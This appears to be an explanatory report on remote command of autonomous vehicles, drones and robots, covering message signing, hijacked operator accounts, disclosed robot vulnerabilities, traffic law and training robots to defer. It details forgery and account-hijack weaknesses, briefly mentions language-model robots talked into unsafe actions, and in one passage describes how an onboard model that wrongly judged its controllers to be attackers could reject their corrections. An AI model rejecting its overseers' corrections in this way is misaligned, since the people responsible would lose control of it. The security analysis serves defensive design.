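Reserve staff who rarely work may also be worse at the job. If they rush to clear a queue, a fleet could repeat the Austin mistake many times in one evening. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives companies guidance on training and assessing remote assistants. Practice on recorded blackouts would be a useful addition, since an ordinary shift won't prepare anyone for hundreds of similar questions in an hour.

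Shanghai requires far more remote staff than Waymo, which has one agent for every 43 vehicles. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) summarises the city's October rules for test and demonstration vehicles, which require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, or one for every three with approval. The guide's author compiled it with language models and says it isn't authoritative. At one officer for every three vehicles, 400 cars would have 133 officers, enough to prevent the queue in the example.

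Remote officers, however many there are, can't help a car that they can't connect to. For that case, the Shanghai rules also require the company to send somebody to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. This is easy to arrange for one car, but ten crews that each need 15 minutes per car, including travel, would take two and a half hours to deal with 100 cars, and longer if the stopped cars have blocked the roads.

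Cars that can leave traffic on their own need rescuing less urgently. While the link works, each car could download a list of nearby places to stop and update it as it drives. If the link fails, the car would head for one of those places and stop in lane only if it could no longer drive safely. The operator would have to give neighbouring cars different places, or a hundred cars could head for the same lay-by and block the road outside it.

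## Forged commands and hijacked controllers

Waymo's cars stood still in San Francisco because answers came late, and Baidu's cars in Wuhan probably stopped because they lost their connection. An attacker could cause the same kind of jam by ordering a fleet to stop, using a forged message or a hijacked operator account.

A robot needs to check whether a command came from its controller, whether it is recent, and whether it makes sense. Cryptography can verify where the command came from and largely whether it is recent, but it can't show that the command makes sense.

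### How a drone checks a signature

A message authentication code is a short number that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. An attacker who changes the message can't calculate the matching code without the key. A checksum doesn't give this protection, because anyone can calculate one.

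MAVLink, a message format that many drones and ground stations use, offers this protection as an option called signing. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, both sides store a 32-byte key, and the sender calculates:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + link number + timestamp)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into 256 bits that look random. A guessed signature has a 1 in 2⁴⁸ (about 1 in 280 trillion) chance of being right. At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker would get one forged message through every 8,900 years on average. The protection is much weaker if the owner derives the key from a short password, which MAVLink allows, because the attacker can then guess the password instead.

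An attacker could record a signed "take off" order and send it again the next day with its signature still valid, so MAVLink includes a timestamp in the signed data. The timestamp must increase with every message. The drone discards a message if its timestamp is older than that of the previous message from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock.

This check keeps out old recordings, but a minute is a long time for a moving aircraft, so commands still need their own expiry times. In the earlier example, where a relay held an order to descend for 40 seconds, the order would pass the check if nothing newer had arrived first.

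The check also depends on the drone's clock, which may be wrong after a restart. MAVLink recommends saving the timestamp at least once a minute. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* says that the autopilot saves it only when somebody sets a key or shuts the drone down properly, and that most people just pull out the battery. The saved time then typically dates from the day the owner set the key, so an old recording might pass until the drone gets the correct time.

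PX4 leaves signing off by default, and a drone without a key accepts every message even if its owner has turned signing on. With signing fully on, PX4 still accepts three kinds of unsigned message: radio status reports, the positions of other aircraft, and collision warnings. The equipment that sends them may not support signing. This is a reasonable compromise, since ignoring a genuine warning could cause a collision, but it also lets forged warnings through.

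Signing methods can also become outdated. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that AI companies have told the US National Security Agency about discoveries that pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems. Those systems don't necessarily include SHA-256, but the report is a good reason to build drones whose signing method the owner can replace.

### When the signature is genuine

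A valid signature shows that the sender had access to the key. Suppose a thief steals a dispatcher's password and orders a delivery robot carrying a laptop to an empty car park. The company's server signs the order like any other. The signature is valid and the timestamp is recent, so the robot has no cryptographic reason to refuse. The controller has been hijacked, and a longer key or a better clock wouldn't help the robot detect it.

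A thief can also copy the key from the drone's memory card, where PX4 stores it. MAVLink uses the same key to sign and check messages, so the thief can then command that drone, or the whole fleet if every drone shares the key. Public-key signatures avoid this problem because the drone stores only a key that can check signatures but not create them. They don't help if the thief has the dispatcher's password.

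A hijacker may not need to send any driving commands. The remote agent in Austin gave an honest but wrong "No" when a Waymo car asked about a school bus, and someone using a stolen agent account could give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose supervisors recheck a random 5 percent of answers and always recognise a false one. They would need 45 false answers to have a 90 percent chance of catching the account:

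1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90

At ten seconds per answer, that takes seven and a half minutes. It would be better to recheck every answer that lets a car pass a school bus, because a random sample is no more likely to include those answers than ones about litter on the back seat.

### Documented cases

In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a small civilian helicopter drone from about 600 metres away. The drone was hovering, but its software calculated that it was climbing, so it descended. A safety pilot took over to prevent a crash.

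Nobody forged a command in this test, so command signing wouldn't have helped. Civil GPS signals had no authentication, and the drone's software didn't catch the error by comparing them with other sensors. The test also weakens the argument for trusting the onboard software. An operator watching the drone could see it sinking while the software calculated that it was rising. A drone that overrides its operator based on GPS alone has the same weakness as MCAS, which relied on a single sensor.

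In 2015, Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington published tests of the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery. Volunteers used it to move small blocks while the team interfered with the network connection. The team could alter the operator's commands or take complete control of the robot because it didn't authenticate what it received. The Raven also had a safety function that halted its arms if a command would have moved them too fast. The researchers could trigger this function repeatedly, which made the robot unusable. In a real operation, these halts could harm the patient even though each one was a correct response to a dangerous command.

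Researchers found similar gaps in commercial robots in 2025 and 2026:

| Robot | What an outsider could do | Missing defence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 robot dog, 2025 | Impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control | Authentication and encryption | None reported |
| The same model, 2026 | Steer it or trigger its emergency stop over its internal Wi-Fi | A login | None reported |
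| Unitree G1 humanoid, 2026 | Take control from Bluetooth range | Authentication of setup messages, and an ownership check in the cloud | Largely fixed |
| DJI Romo vacuums, 2026 | Control thousands of other people's machines | A check on which machines an owner's token covered | Fixed |
| Shark vacuums, 2026 | Command other vacuums with one vacuum's certificate | Limits on what each certificate could reach | Fixed |

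Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, described the robot dog's flaws in two advisories, both titled *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*. One of the 2026 flaws allowed an attacker on the local network to cut off the real operator and keep them from taking back control. That operator can't send a stop command, so the robot needs a physical button or a separate radio for stopping.

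DJI's robot vacuums used authentication, but the company's servers didn't check which machines a token covered. Fortune (2026) reports that the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal extracted the token that proved ownership of a single DJI vacuum, and the servers then treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. DJI has since issued a fix, according to OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026). A machine therefore has to check that a command comes from its own controller, not just from a valid customer of the same company.

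Unitree had a similar fault. Its cloud service would give a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Olivier Laflamme, the researcher who found the flaws, said one hacked robot could pass the attack to the next one in range, though the test involved only two robots in one room. Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026. In August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) described the fixed firmware versions as unverified. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that firmware released on 1 September should block the attack, but that Laflamme hasn't tested it.

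Azdoufal also remotely changed the memory and speech of a journalist's Eiliko, a toy robot made by Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports Azdoufal's claim that an attacker could do the same to the whole fleet at once. The claim is unproven, since Azdoufal demonstrated the attack on one toy, but it is plausible because Azdoufal also had access to conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots.

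These cases may be typical of the flaws that researchers publish. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a new database of publicly disclosed weaknesses, 255 of them specific to robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of these over a network without a login or any action by the user, and only 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix. The group behind the database judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety. These figures don't show how many robots are vulnerable, because researchers choose which products to test and each flaw counts once, however many robots it affects.

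People have also talked robots controlled by language models into unsafe actions. *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) covers this type of risk.

### Strange orders can be genuine

A legitimate order can look as suspicious as a malicious one. Suppose police are clearing a street because of a gas leak, and the operator tells a delivery robot to abandon its route and go to a car park. A thief who can sign commands could send exactly the same order. A robot that rejects implausible orders may refuse the operator as well as the thief, but one that checks only the signature will obey the thief.

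Suppose a robot fleet receives ten genuine emergency orders that look strange and one strange order from a thief in a year. A filter that rejects all strange orders prevents one theft but also blocks ten emergency orders. That is worthwhile only if obeying the thief is more than ten times as bad as refusing an emergency order, which is hard to believe when the loss is a laptop and the emergency is a gas leak. The thief can also adapt, for example by sending an ordinary change of delivery address. The filter then stops no thefts and still blocks the emergency orders.

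Letting the onboard model decide that its controller has been hijacked creates a further danger. A faulty model could wrongly classify the people responsible for it as attackers and reject their corrections, which corrigibility requires it to accept.

I think the robot should treat physical danger differently from a suspicious purpose. Its sensors provide good evidence about whether the way to the car park is clear, so it can refuse to drive into someone, whoever sent the order. They provide almost no evidence about why somebody wants it there, but the designers can limit what a thief gains. The robot could go to the car park but keep its parcel compartment locked until the customer enters a code. It would then comply with the police evacuation, while the thief would still have to break it open to get the parcel.

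### The forged stop

The arguments from decision theory supported obeying every stop order and checking all other commands. This works well for one delivery robot on a pavement, because obeying a forged stop delays a parcel, while ignoring a genuine one could injure somebody.

Accepting every stop command is less safe for a train, because a forged command may leave it less able to stop. Many American freight trains have a device on the last wagon that can apply the rear brakes when it receives a radio command from the locomotive. In July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that the radio link relies on a checksum, so an outsider could forge brake commands. SecurityWeek reports that the link has no authentication or encryption. According to CISA's warning, quoted in Luczak's *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*, an attacker could stop a train suddenly or even "induce brake failure".

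A forged stop can do most harm when it reaches a whole fleet. Suppose one order makes 3,000 driverless cars, about the size of Waymo's fleet, brake to a halt wherever they are, and 300 of them are on expressways. With the traffic assumed in the Wuhan example, the chance that another vehicle hits a given stopped car within half an hour is 8.6 percent. The expected number of collisions is:

300 × 0.086 ≈ 26

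The rule fails here because it treats all stop commands alike. A button on the side of a robot stops one machine and must be pressed by someone standing there, while a fleet-wide radio order stops thousands and may come from another country. A robot can reasonably accept the button press without proof of identity, but a fleet-wide order should require authentication and should normally make each car leave traffic before it stops. A forged order would then shut down the service for a while, which is expensive but much less dangerous than stopping cars in traffic.

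Sometimes the whole fleet needs to halt at once. If a faulty update stops the cars from detecting pedestrians, looking for a parking space could be more dangerous than braking. The operator therefore also needs an immediate-stop command, and could require two people to approve it.

Suppose the second approval takes a minute, during which 3,000 cars drive a total of 50 hours. If the fault causes one serious crash every 10,000 hours of driving, the delay adds 0.005 crashes. Blocking a forged stop prevents 26 crashes. If all these crashes are equally serious, the second approval is worthwhile as long as there is at least one forged attempt for every 5,200 genuine stops. But if the fault causes a crash every 10 hours of driving, the delay adds 5 crashes, and the second approval is worthwhile only if there is at least one forged attempt for about every five genuine stops.

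These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the severity of the fault matters. One person could be allowed to halt the cars in a single district immediately while a colleague reviews the order for the rest. Any order to restart should need the full set of checks, since it is an order to proceed.

### Limiting a stolen account

Two-person approval assumes that an attacker can't easily take over both accounts. If each account independently has a 1 percent chance of being hijacked in a year, the chance that both are is 0.01 percent. But if both people log in through the same server, an attacker who controls that server may be able to get an order approved without either of them. The vehicle itself should therefore check two signatures made with keys stored on separate systems. The second person also has to look at the order before approving it, which is harder to ensure.

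For most commands, limiting how many vehicles one account can reach does little harm. Nobody has a good reason to send 3,000 cars the same steering path. If an account can command only 20 vehicles a minute, a hijacker needs two and a half hours to reach the whole fleet, which gives staff time to notice.

Some companies already limit what remote operators' accounts can do. Tesla told Markey in a letter that its operators can connect to a vehicle only when internal software assigns them one. Waymo gives each agent's account only the features that agent is certified to use, so a stolen junior account shouldn't be able to use the tool that makes a stopped car creep forward. These precautions are sensible, but they make the software that assigns cars and permissions a more valuable target.

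A second channel can help when an attacker controls only one network. For example, a drone could have a separate radio for ending its flight. Suppose each of two channels works 99 percent of the time and fails independently. A command that must arrive on both gets through 98 percent of the time. If either is enough, the command gets through 99.99 percent of the time, but an attacker has to take over only one channel to forge it. Either channel should be enough to stop a single vehicle, but cutting a drone's motors over a crowd should require both. Neither arrangement helps if an attacker has hijacked a control room that sends commands on both channels.

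The most dependable protection is a limit that nobody can remove remotely. Aurora built its trucks without any remote control of steering, braking or acceleration. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, points out that this prevents both outsiders and Aurora's own staff from driving the trucks remotely. Even an attacker with a stolen password couldn't do it. The drawback is that Aurora can't remotely drive a stuck truck out of the way, as Tesla can with a car. Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving is a compromise, and it protects against a hijacked account only if the car enforces the limit and the account can't change it.

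Anyone who can install new software can remove such limits. PX4 prevents a similar problem with signing keys by accepting a new key only through a USB cable, so an attacker has to reach the drone physically. A car company could put its speed and distance limits on a separate computer that only a technician at the car can change, but faults in that computer would then be slow to repair. Waymo updated 3,067 cars after the school bus recall, and sending a technician to each would have taken much longer. This is a good reason to keep the protected part small enough that it rarely needs changing.

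### Proposed rules for drones

The American proposal for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight includes cybersecurity duties, which Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025) describes in detail. The FAA published it jointly with the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). It would require operators to:

- protect their software, hardware and networks from unauthorised access
- give employees only the access they need for their jobs, and revoke it when they leave
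- prepare for cyberattacks and review their policy at least once a year
- report loss of control or unauthorised access to the FAA within 96 hours

Companies that provide flight planning, tracking and traffic management for drones would have similar duties and also have to measure how well their security works. Manufacturers would have to protect a drone's equipment and networks against "Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions", which include malware but exclude physical attacks and jamming. DLA Piper (2025) adds that certain personnel would need a TSA security threat assessment. This assessment helps guard against dishonest employees, whose commands would pass every signature check.

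The proposal sets goals and leaves the methods to the companies, so it doesn't prescribe message signing or two-person approval. Crowell & Moring warn that this leaves risky room for interpretation. But it also lets companies replace a signing method that becomes insecure without waiting for a new rule. A drone that accepts unsigned flight commands over an open radio link seems unlikely to meet the manufacturers' duty, and it would help if the FAA said so explicitly.

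The reporting deadline is also flawed because the 96 hours start when the incident occurs, even if the operator discovers it later. If a hijacker copied a fleet's keys and waited a week before using them, the deadline would pass before the first drone changed course. Ryan also mentions a US Government Accountability Office report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

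## Who is in command in law and at the scene

A valid digital signature can show that a command came from a company's control room, but it doesn't determine who is responsible if the car obeys and injures someone. Traffic law developed on the assumption that a single driver watches the road, makes the decisions and is responsible for them. When a remote worker makes part of a decision, lawmakers can treat that worker as the driver, hold a company responsible, or create a new legal role. People in the road also give orders, and a police officer's directions usually override a traffic light.

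### Germany's two sets of rules

Germany regulates remotely driven and driverless vehicles separately, and the two sets of rules settle a disagreement in opposite ways.

Under Germany's remote-driving regulation, in force since December 2025, the person at the control station is the driver and has a driver's duties. The vehicle has no automated driver that could reject a command, though aids such as automatic emergency braking can still intervene. If the link fails, the vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

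Since 2021, the German Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle but isn't its driver. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor gives it. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Nuro and Zoox described a similar veto to Senator Markey, but German law requires the veto.

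This duty covers manoeuvres, so it might not have stopped the car in Austin, which acted on a wrong answer about a school bus.

The Act also requires the vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition when its radio link breaks or somebody gains unauthorised access to the link. The vehicle must stop in the safest place it can, which rules out some of what reportedly happened in Wuhan. But a cloud failure would still force a whole fleet to stop, even if every car could have finished its trip safely. Someone with a jammer could also stop cars that comply with the Act, without forging any commands.

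### Britain, California and the UN

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A car therefore isn't travelling autonomously while a remote worker watches it constantly, ready to brake. Having a remote worker who waits for the car to send a question probably doesn't disqualify it.

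The Act makes companies responsible rather than a driver. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the car drives. When nobody inside is in charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the journey. The Act gives the car no explicit right to refuse a remote order, but the car must be capable of driving safely and legally, so one that obeyed every order would be hard to authorise. The Act leaves the handling of lost connections to more detailed requirements. The government has planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

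California's vehicle code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. That definition made sense for test cars in 2012, when the state passed the law. In a fleet of thousands, the person who engaged the software may be a depot worker who went home hours ago. The code also requires a car to be able to stop completely if its automation fails and the operator doesn't take over, but an automation failure is different from a lost connection to the remote controller.

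The state's newer rules place more responsibility on the company. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new standards for remote operations staff and an emergency power to close an area to autonomous vehicles. Those already inside must leave, and no others may enter. A company whose vehicles break this rule can have its permit restricted or suspended.

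An order to leave the area reaches the car through the company, so a car that has lost its link won't receive it. Its onboard software needs to recognise a fire engine blocking the street and turn back without being told.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems covers vehicle approval. It requires the manufacturer to show that the system is safe, including when something fails, but national law still determines who the driver is. The same car with the same software could therefore have a remote driver in one country and none in another.

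### Is a remote agent driving?

Waymo told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that its vehicle is "always in charge of the dynamic driving task", the engineering term for steering, braking and watching the road. It said its remote agents provide guidance but "do not remotely drive the vehicles", and that their information is "just one additional input".

Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that these answers avoid the question. An agent who tells the car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving, and Koopman says this happened in a reported Waymo mishap. Being "in charge" of a task is also different from performing all of it. An accelerator pedal has for decades been only "one additional input" to a car's computer, but whoever presses it is still driving.

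Koopman is right that a remote agent can perform part of the driving task. If a car waits at a light until the agent answers "green", the answer makes it move. Waymo's argument that its software may reject the advice is a weak reply when the software has little evidence of its own.

But the pedal comparison is too broad. A passenger who tells a human driver that the light has changed also supplies a decisive input, as does a police officer who waves a car through a junction, but neither is driving. The agent differs from both because the company employs the agent to complete a task its software couldn't. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible for the agent's answer, but a weaker reason to treat the agent as the driver of the whole car.

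Koopman also suggests that a Waymo reverts to SAE Level 2 for a few tens of seconds when it requests help. At Level 2, a person must constantly supervise the driving. An agent who has answered one question about a traffic light would then also be responsible for a cyclist approaching from behind, whom the agent may never have looked for. Germany's technical supervisor seems a better model for this work, since the law gives the supervisor specific duties without treating them as the driver.

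### What depends on the answer

An injured pedestrian's claim for compensation may not depend much on whether the agent was driving. An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence at work, whatever the job is called, and in Germany a vehicle's keeper is liable even without fault. The pedestrian still has to find out what the agent did, which is recorded in logs the company holds.

Whether the agent counts as the driver matters much more for offences and licences. If the agent is the driver, a wrong answer about a red light could be that person's traffic offence, and a court could take away their licence. If nobody is driving, the authorities can act only against the company, for instance through its permit.

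Some of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, which makes it harder to treat them as drivers. A Texas court could not easily summon a worker there over an illegal pass in Austin, and a Philippine licence doesn't show that the worker knows Texas law. Koopman lists qualification, licensing, jurisdiction and accountability as the questions to answer if these workers are drivers.

Waymo already vets its agents much as an employer would vet drivers. They must hold a driving licence and pass checks of their driving history, repeated drug tests and an assessment for colour blindness, which suggests that their job includes reading traffic lights. These precautions are sensible, but they are company policy, so Waymo can relax them or decide for itself who has failed. It couldn't do that with a state licence for agents.

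Calling every agent a driver could also backfire by making cars wait longer in traffic. If answering a question exposes a worker to prosecution and staying silent doesn't, the worker is safer not answering. Making the company responsible for late answers as well as wrong ones would avoid this. Koopman's own test, whether the car and its remote assistants are acceptably safe in combination, seems the most useful one for a regulator.

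### Closed lanes and a police roadblock

In November 2026 California's regulators had to deal with cars that ignored people and equipment on the road. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November, under both the company's commercial and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

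Paoletto (2026) describes the two incidents that the DMV cited in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

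Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can resume the trips in California. In the meantime, it plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes one filing's description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. That filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated the software to reduce the problem. It lists three more on 9 November, when cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. None of the incidents involved a collision or injury.

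The dates don't match. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) puts the Highway 101 incident on 5 November, before the update, but Rivers puts it the day before the roadblock. There may have been two groups of three cars. Either way, the 9 November incidents are strong evidence that the update wasn't enough, even if the same software only misread one closure three times.

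NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, dated 2 July 2026, had already described the danger of Waymo's cars driving at speed in freeway construction zones.

Neither Wilkins nor Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) mentions a remote agent in any of these cases. The filing describes a fault in the onboard software, which apparently didn't recognise that the lanes were closed. If the software classifies a closed lane as open, the lane doesn't trigger a request for help, and without a request no agent would normally notice the mistake.

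Asking an agent would also have been difficult at freeway speed. At 65 mph a car covers 145 metres in five seconds, so it would have needed to slow down well before the cones to give the agent time to answer.

The roadblock was harder to interpret because the officers gave no hand signal. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a "traffic break", patrol cars with flashing lights zigzag slowly across every lane so that nobody can overtake, often to make room for someone to clear debris ahead. Hogan didn't know the practice when first caught behind one, but slowed down and stayed back. A car could do the same without understanding the manoeuvre, by never overtaking a police car that is moving across the lanes with its lights on.

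### When the officer disappears from view

The other November recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. A Waymo could stop for an officer's signal and then fail to stay stopped, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo finished installing the new software on 6 November.

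A car that loses sight of the officer directing it is much like one that loses its remote link, because it has received a valid order but can no longer check whether that order still applies. Permission to move should expire quickly, but an order to stay put shouldn't expire just because a lorry has blocked the car's view of the officer.

Suppose that officers direct traffic at a junction for 20 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that the officer left during a five-second obstruction is about:

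5 / 1,200 ≈ 0.4%

Even after a full minute, it is only about 5 percent. The car should therefore assume that the order stands until it sees a new signal or clearly sees that no officer is in the junction. If no officer is there, it could wait to see whether other traffic is following the lights again, and ask an agent if it still can't tell.

### Ranking an officer, an agent and a map

California law requires drivers to obey traffic signals unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise. A car's software needs a similar order of priority, but it must also account for remote instructions and people who only look like officers. The table gives one possible ranking. The car should never follow an instruction to drive into a person or a solid object.

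| Source | Order to stop | Order to go against a light, sign or map |
|---|---|---|
| Any person in the road | Obey at first, then ask an agent | Ignore |
| Apparent officer or road worker | Obey until released | Obey slowly, if other traffic is being held |
| Remote agent | Obey | Treat as evidence, but don't let it cancel an officer's stop |
| Stored map | Obey unless newer evidence contradicts it | Never sufficient |

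The officer should outrank the agent because the agent sees only what the car transmits, and the officer may know about something no camera on the car can see, such as an ambulance coming round the corner. An officer can also phone the company, and an instruction the agent accurately passes on has the officer's authority.

The map has the lowest priority because it is the oldest information. Cones are instructions left by road workers, so they should override a map that shows the lane as open.

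But some map entries restrict where the car may drive rather than describe the road. Hogan raises the case of a police detour that leads onto a highway where the robotaxi isn't allowed to drive. The officer has authority over the junction but probably doesn't know about the restriction, and gave the order assuming any car could follow it. The car should stop before the ramp and connect the officer to an agent, who can ask for another way out. If the officer needs the road cleared at once, pulling onto a verge or into a driveway would be better than blocking the road or joining the highway.

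### Recognising an impostor

Hogan also asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. Anyone can buy a high-visibility vest, and the car can't authenticate a hand gesture. It can check for a uniform, a patrol car and whether the person is standing where an officer normally would, but an impostor can copy all of these. The behaviour of other traffic is harder to fake. If a real officer is waving the car through, drivers on the crossing road have usually stopped even though their light is green.

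Suppose that 1,000 people in vests wave cars through red lights and 10 of them are impostors. A car that always obeys makes 10 dangerous crossings. Now suppose it goes only if the crossing traffic appears to be held, and that this appears to be so in 5 percent of the impostor cases and 90 percent of the genuine ones:

Dangerous crossings: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

Genuine officers not obeyed at once: 990 × 0.1 = 99

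The check prevents 9.5 dangerous crossings but causes 99 delays, about ten for each crossing prevented. That is worthwhile if each delay lasts only as long as it takes to ask an agent. The check works less well at an empty junction, where there is no crossing traffic to watch, but a wrong crossing there is also less likely to lead to a collision.

Police could carry a device that sends a signed message to nearby cars. A valid message would be strong evidence that the sender is an officer, until somebody stole a device. The lack of a message would mean little, because a passer-by who stops traffic after a crash won't have the device and may be the only person who can see the casualty. An agent could also phone the police dispatcher to ask whether an officer is at that junction. The call would take too long for a moving car, but most cars at a controlled junction are stopped.

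False stop orders are easier to give and usually less dangerous. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Obeying a false stop order normally delays the trip by a few minutes, but it can put a passenger in danger if someone stands in front of the car to rob or harass them. The car can't drive through that person, and it may not be able to tell a threat from an argument.

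When someone blocks the car, a remote agent can talk to the passenger, call the police and permit the car to reverse or drive round if there is room. If the person appears to be an officer, the agent should confirm with the dispatcher before releasing the car. Otherwise, someone with a stolen agent account could send a car through a real police line.

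## Training a model to defer correctly

Ordinary code can discard an unsigned or expired order, and a stop command should bypass the learned software altogether, as Carey proposed. But a car needs a trained model to interpret a camera image and weigh it against a remote agent's answer. For example, it must recognise a police officer before it can rank the officer above a remote agent, and it must detect a school bus's stop arm before it can reject a wrong answer about the bus.

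### Five responses to a command

The behaviour to train for is a function with five inputs:

response = f(command, source, age, local readings, confidence)

The source is the verified sender. The age is the time since the last picture the sender had, because a command can arrive promptly and still be based on an old picture. The confidence is the onboard model's estimate of the probability that its own interpretation is correct. The table shows how the five possible responses apply to the delivery robot.

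| Response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The order is a stop, or it is recent and the sensors show no hazard | Operator orders a stop |
| Comply within limits | The sensors can't settle the question, and a mistake at low speed would do little harm | Object could be a bag, so the robot creeps forward |
| Ask again | The order is old or ambiguous, and waiting is safe | "Proceed" arrives 40 seconds late |
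| Refuse | The sensors give direct evidence of a hazard | "Proceed" would take the robot into a wall |
| Fail-safe default | The robot has no order it can rely on | Link fails on a tramline, so the robot clears the line and stops |

*RationalVLA* (2025) gives a robot model a way to refuse instructions, which ordinary learned policies may lack. Its large model reads the instruction and the camera image, then sends the smaller policy either a signal to act or one that rejects the instruction.

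That still covers only two of the five responses. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is too blunt, because most actions need a limit on their scope, and refusal is the case where that limit is zero. A robot could therefore learn to output a maximum speed, such as 2 metres per second beside an empty bag, 0.3 beside an unidentified object and zero in front of a wall. A small error in that speed would usually do less harm than a wrong choice between going and stopping.

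### TEAR: learning when to switch

In *TEAR*, Zhang, Liu and Li (2026) trained a program that switches control of a robot arm between a remote person and the robot's own model. The program gives one of them full control at any moment, unlike the blended control that Belsare and colleagues tested. The task was to put oranges on a plate in simulation and yellow toy ducks on a plate with a real arm.

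The program runs on the robot's side of the link and uses four kinds of input:

- the link's latency, jitter (how much the latency varies) and packet loss
- four visual scores, for progress, stagnation, the gripper's engagement with the target, and signs that something has gone wrong
- the positions of the arm's joints
- which side has control now

Three of the visual scores come from CLIP, a ready-made model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The team chose two opposite descriptions for each score, such as one of progress and one of no progress. If s₊ and s₋ are the image's matches with the two descriptions and λ is a fixed scale, the score is:

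e^(λs₊) / (e^(λs₊) + e^(λs₋))

The stagnation score instead measures how little the recent images differ from one another.

Experts first did the task while switching by hand between the two controllers, in 40 simulated episodes and 30 real ones. A small neural network then learned to predict whether the expert was about to switch. It doesn't have to predict which controller takes over, since there are only two.

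Control changes when the network's score reaches 0.40. It can change again only after the score has fallen below 0.30 and a cooldown of 20 updates has passed (a third of a second in simulation and two-thirds of a second on the real arm). With a single threshold and no cooldown, a score hovering around 0.40 could switch control back and forth many times a second.

The team deliberately degraded the link for the tests. Every eight seconds, it could switch between three levels, with round-trip delays of 50, 250 and 500 milliseconds and packet losses of 0, 25 and 100 percent. If the real arm received no command for 500 milliseconds, it treated the last one as stale and held its position.

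| Setting | Controller | Successes | Average time when successful | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Person only | 9 of 10 | 15.3 s | 100% |
| Simulation | Robot's model only | 6 of 10 | 33.4 s | 0% |
| Simulation | TEAR | 9 of 10 | 45.2 s | 19.8% |
| Real arm | Person only | 10 of 10 | 28.3 s | 100% |
| Real arm | Robot's model only | 5 of 10 | 59.5 s | 0% |
| Real arm | TEAR | 9 of 10 | 63.7 s | 27.4% |

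TEAR nearly matched full human control and beat the robot's own model by 30 to 40 percentage points. With only ten trials per setting, the 95 percent intervals for nine successes (60 to 98 percent) and six (31 to 83 percent) overlap. Combining the two settings gives better evidence, with 18 successes in 20 for TEAR against 11 in 20 for the robot's model.

TEAR saves less human effort than the step counts suggest, because it is slow. The person controls the robot for about 20 percent of 45 seconds, or 9 seconds, compared with 15 seconds when the person did everything. On the real arm, the figures are about 17 and 28 seconds. Human control time therefore falls by roughly 40 percent, but somebody still has to be ready throughout the episode to take over.

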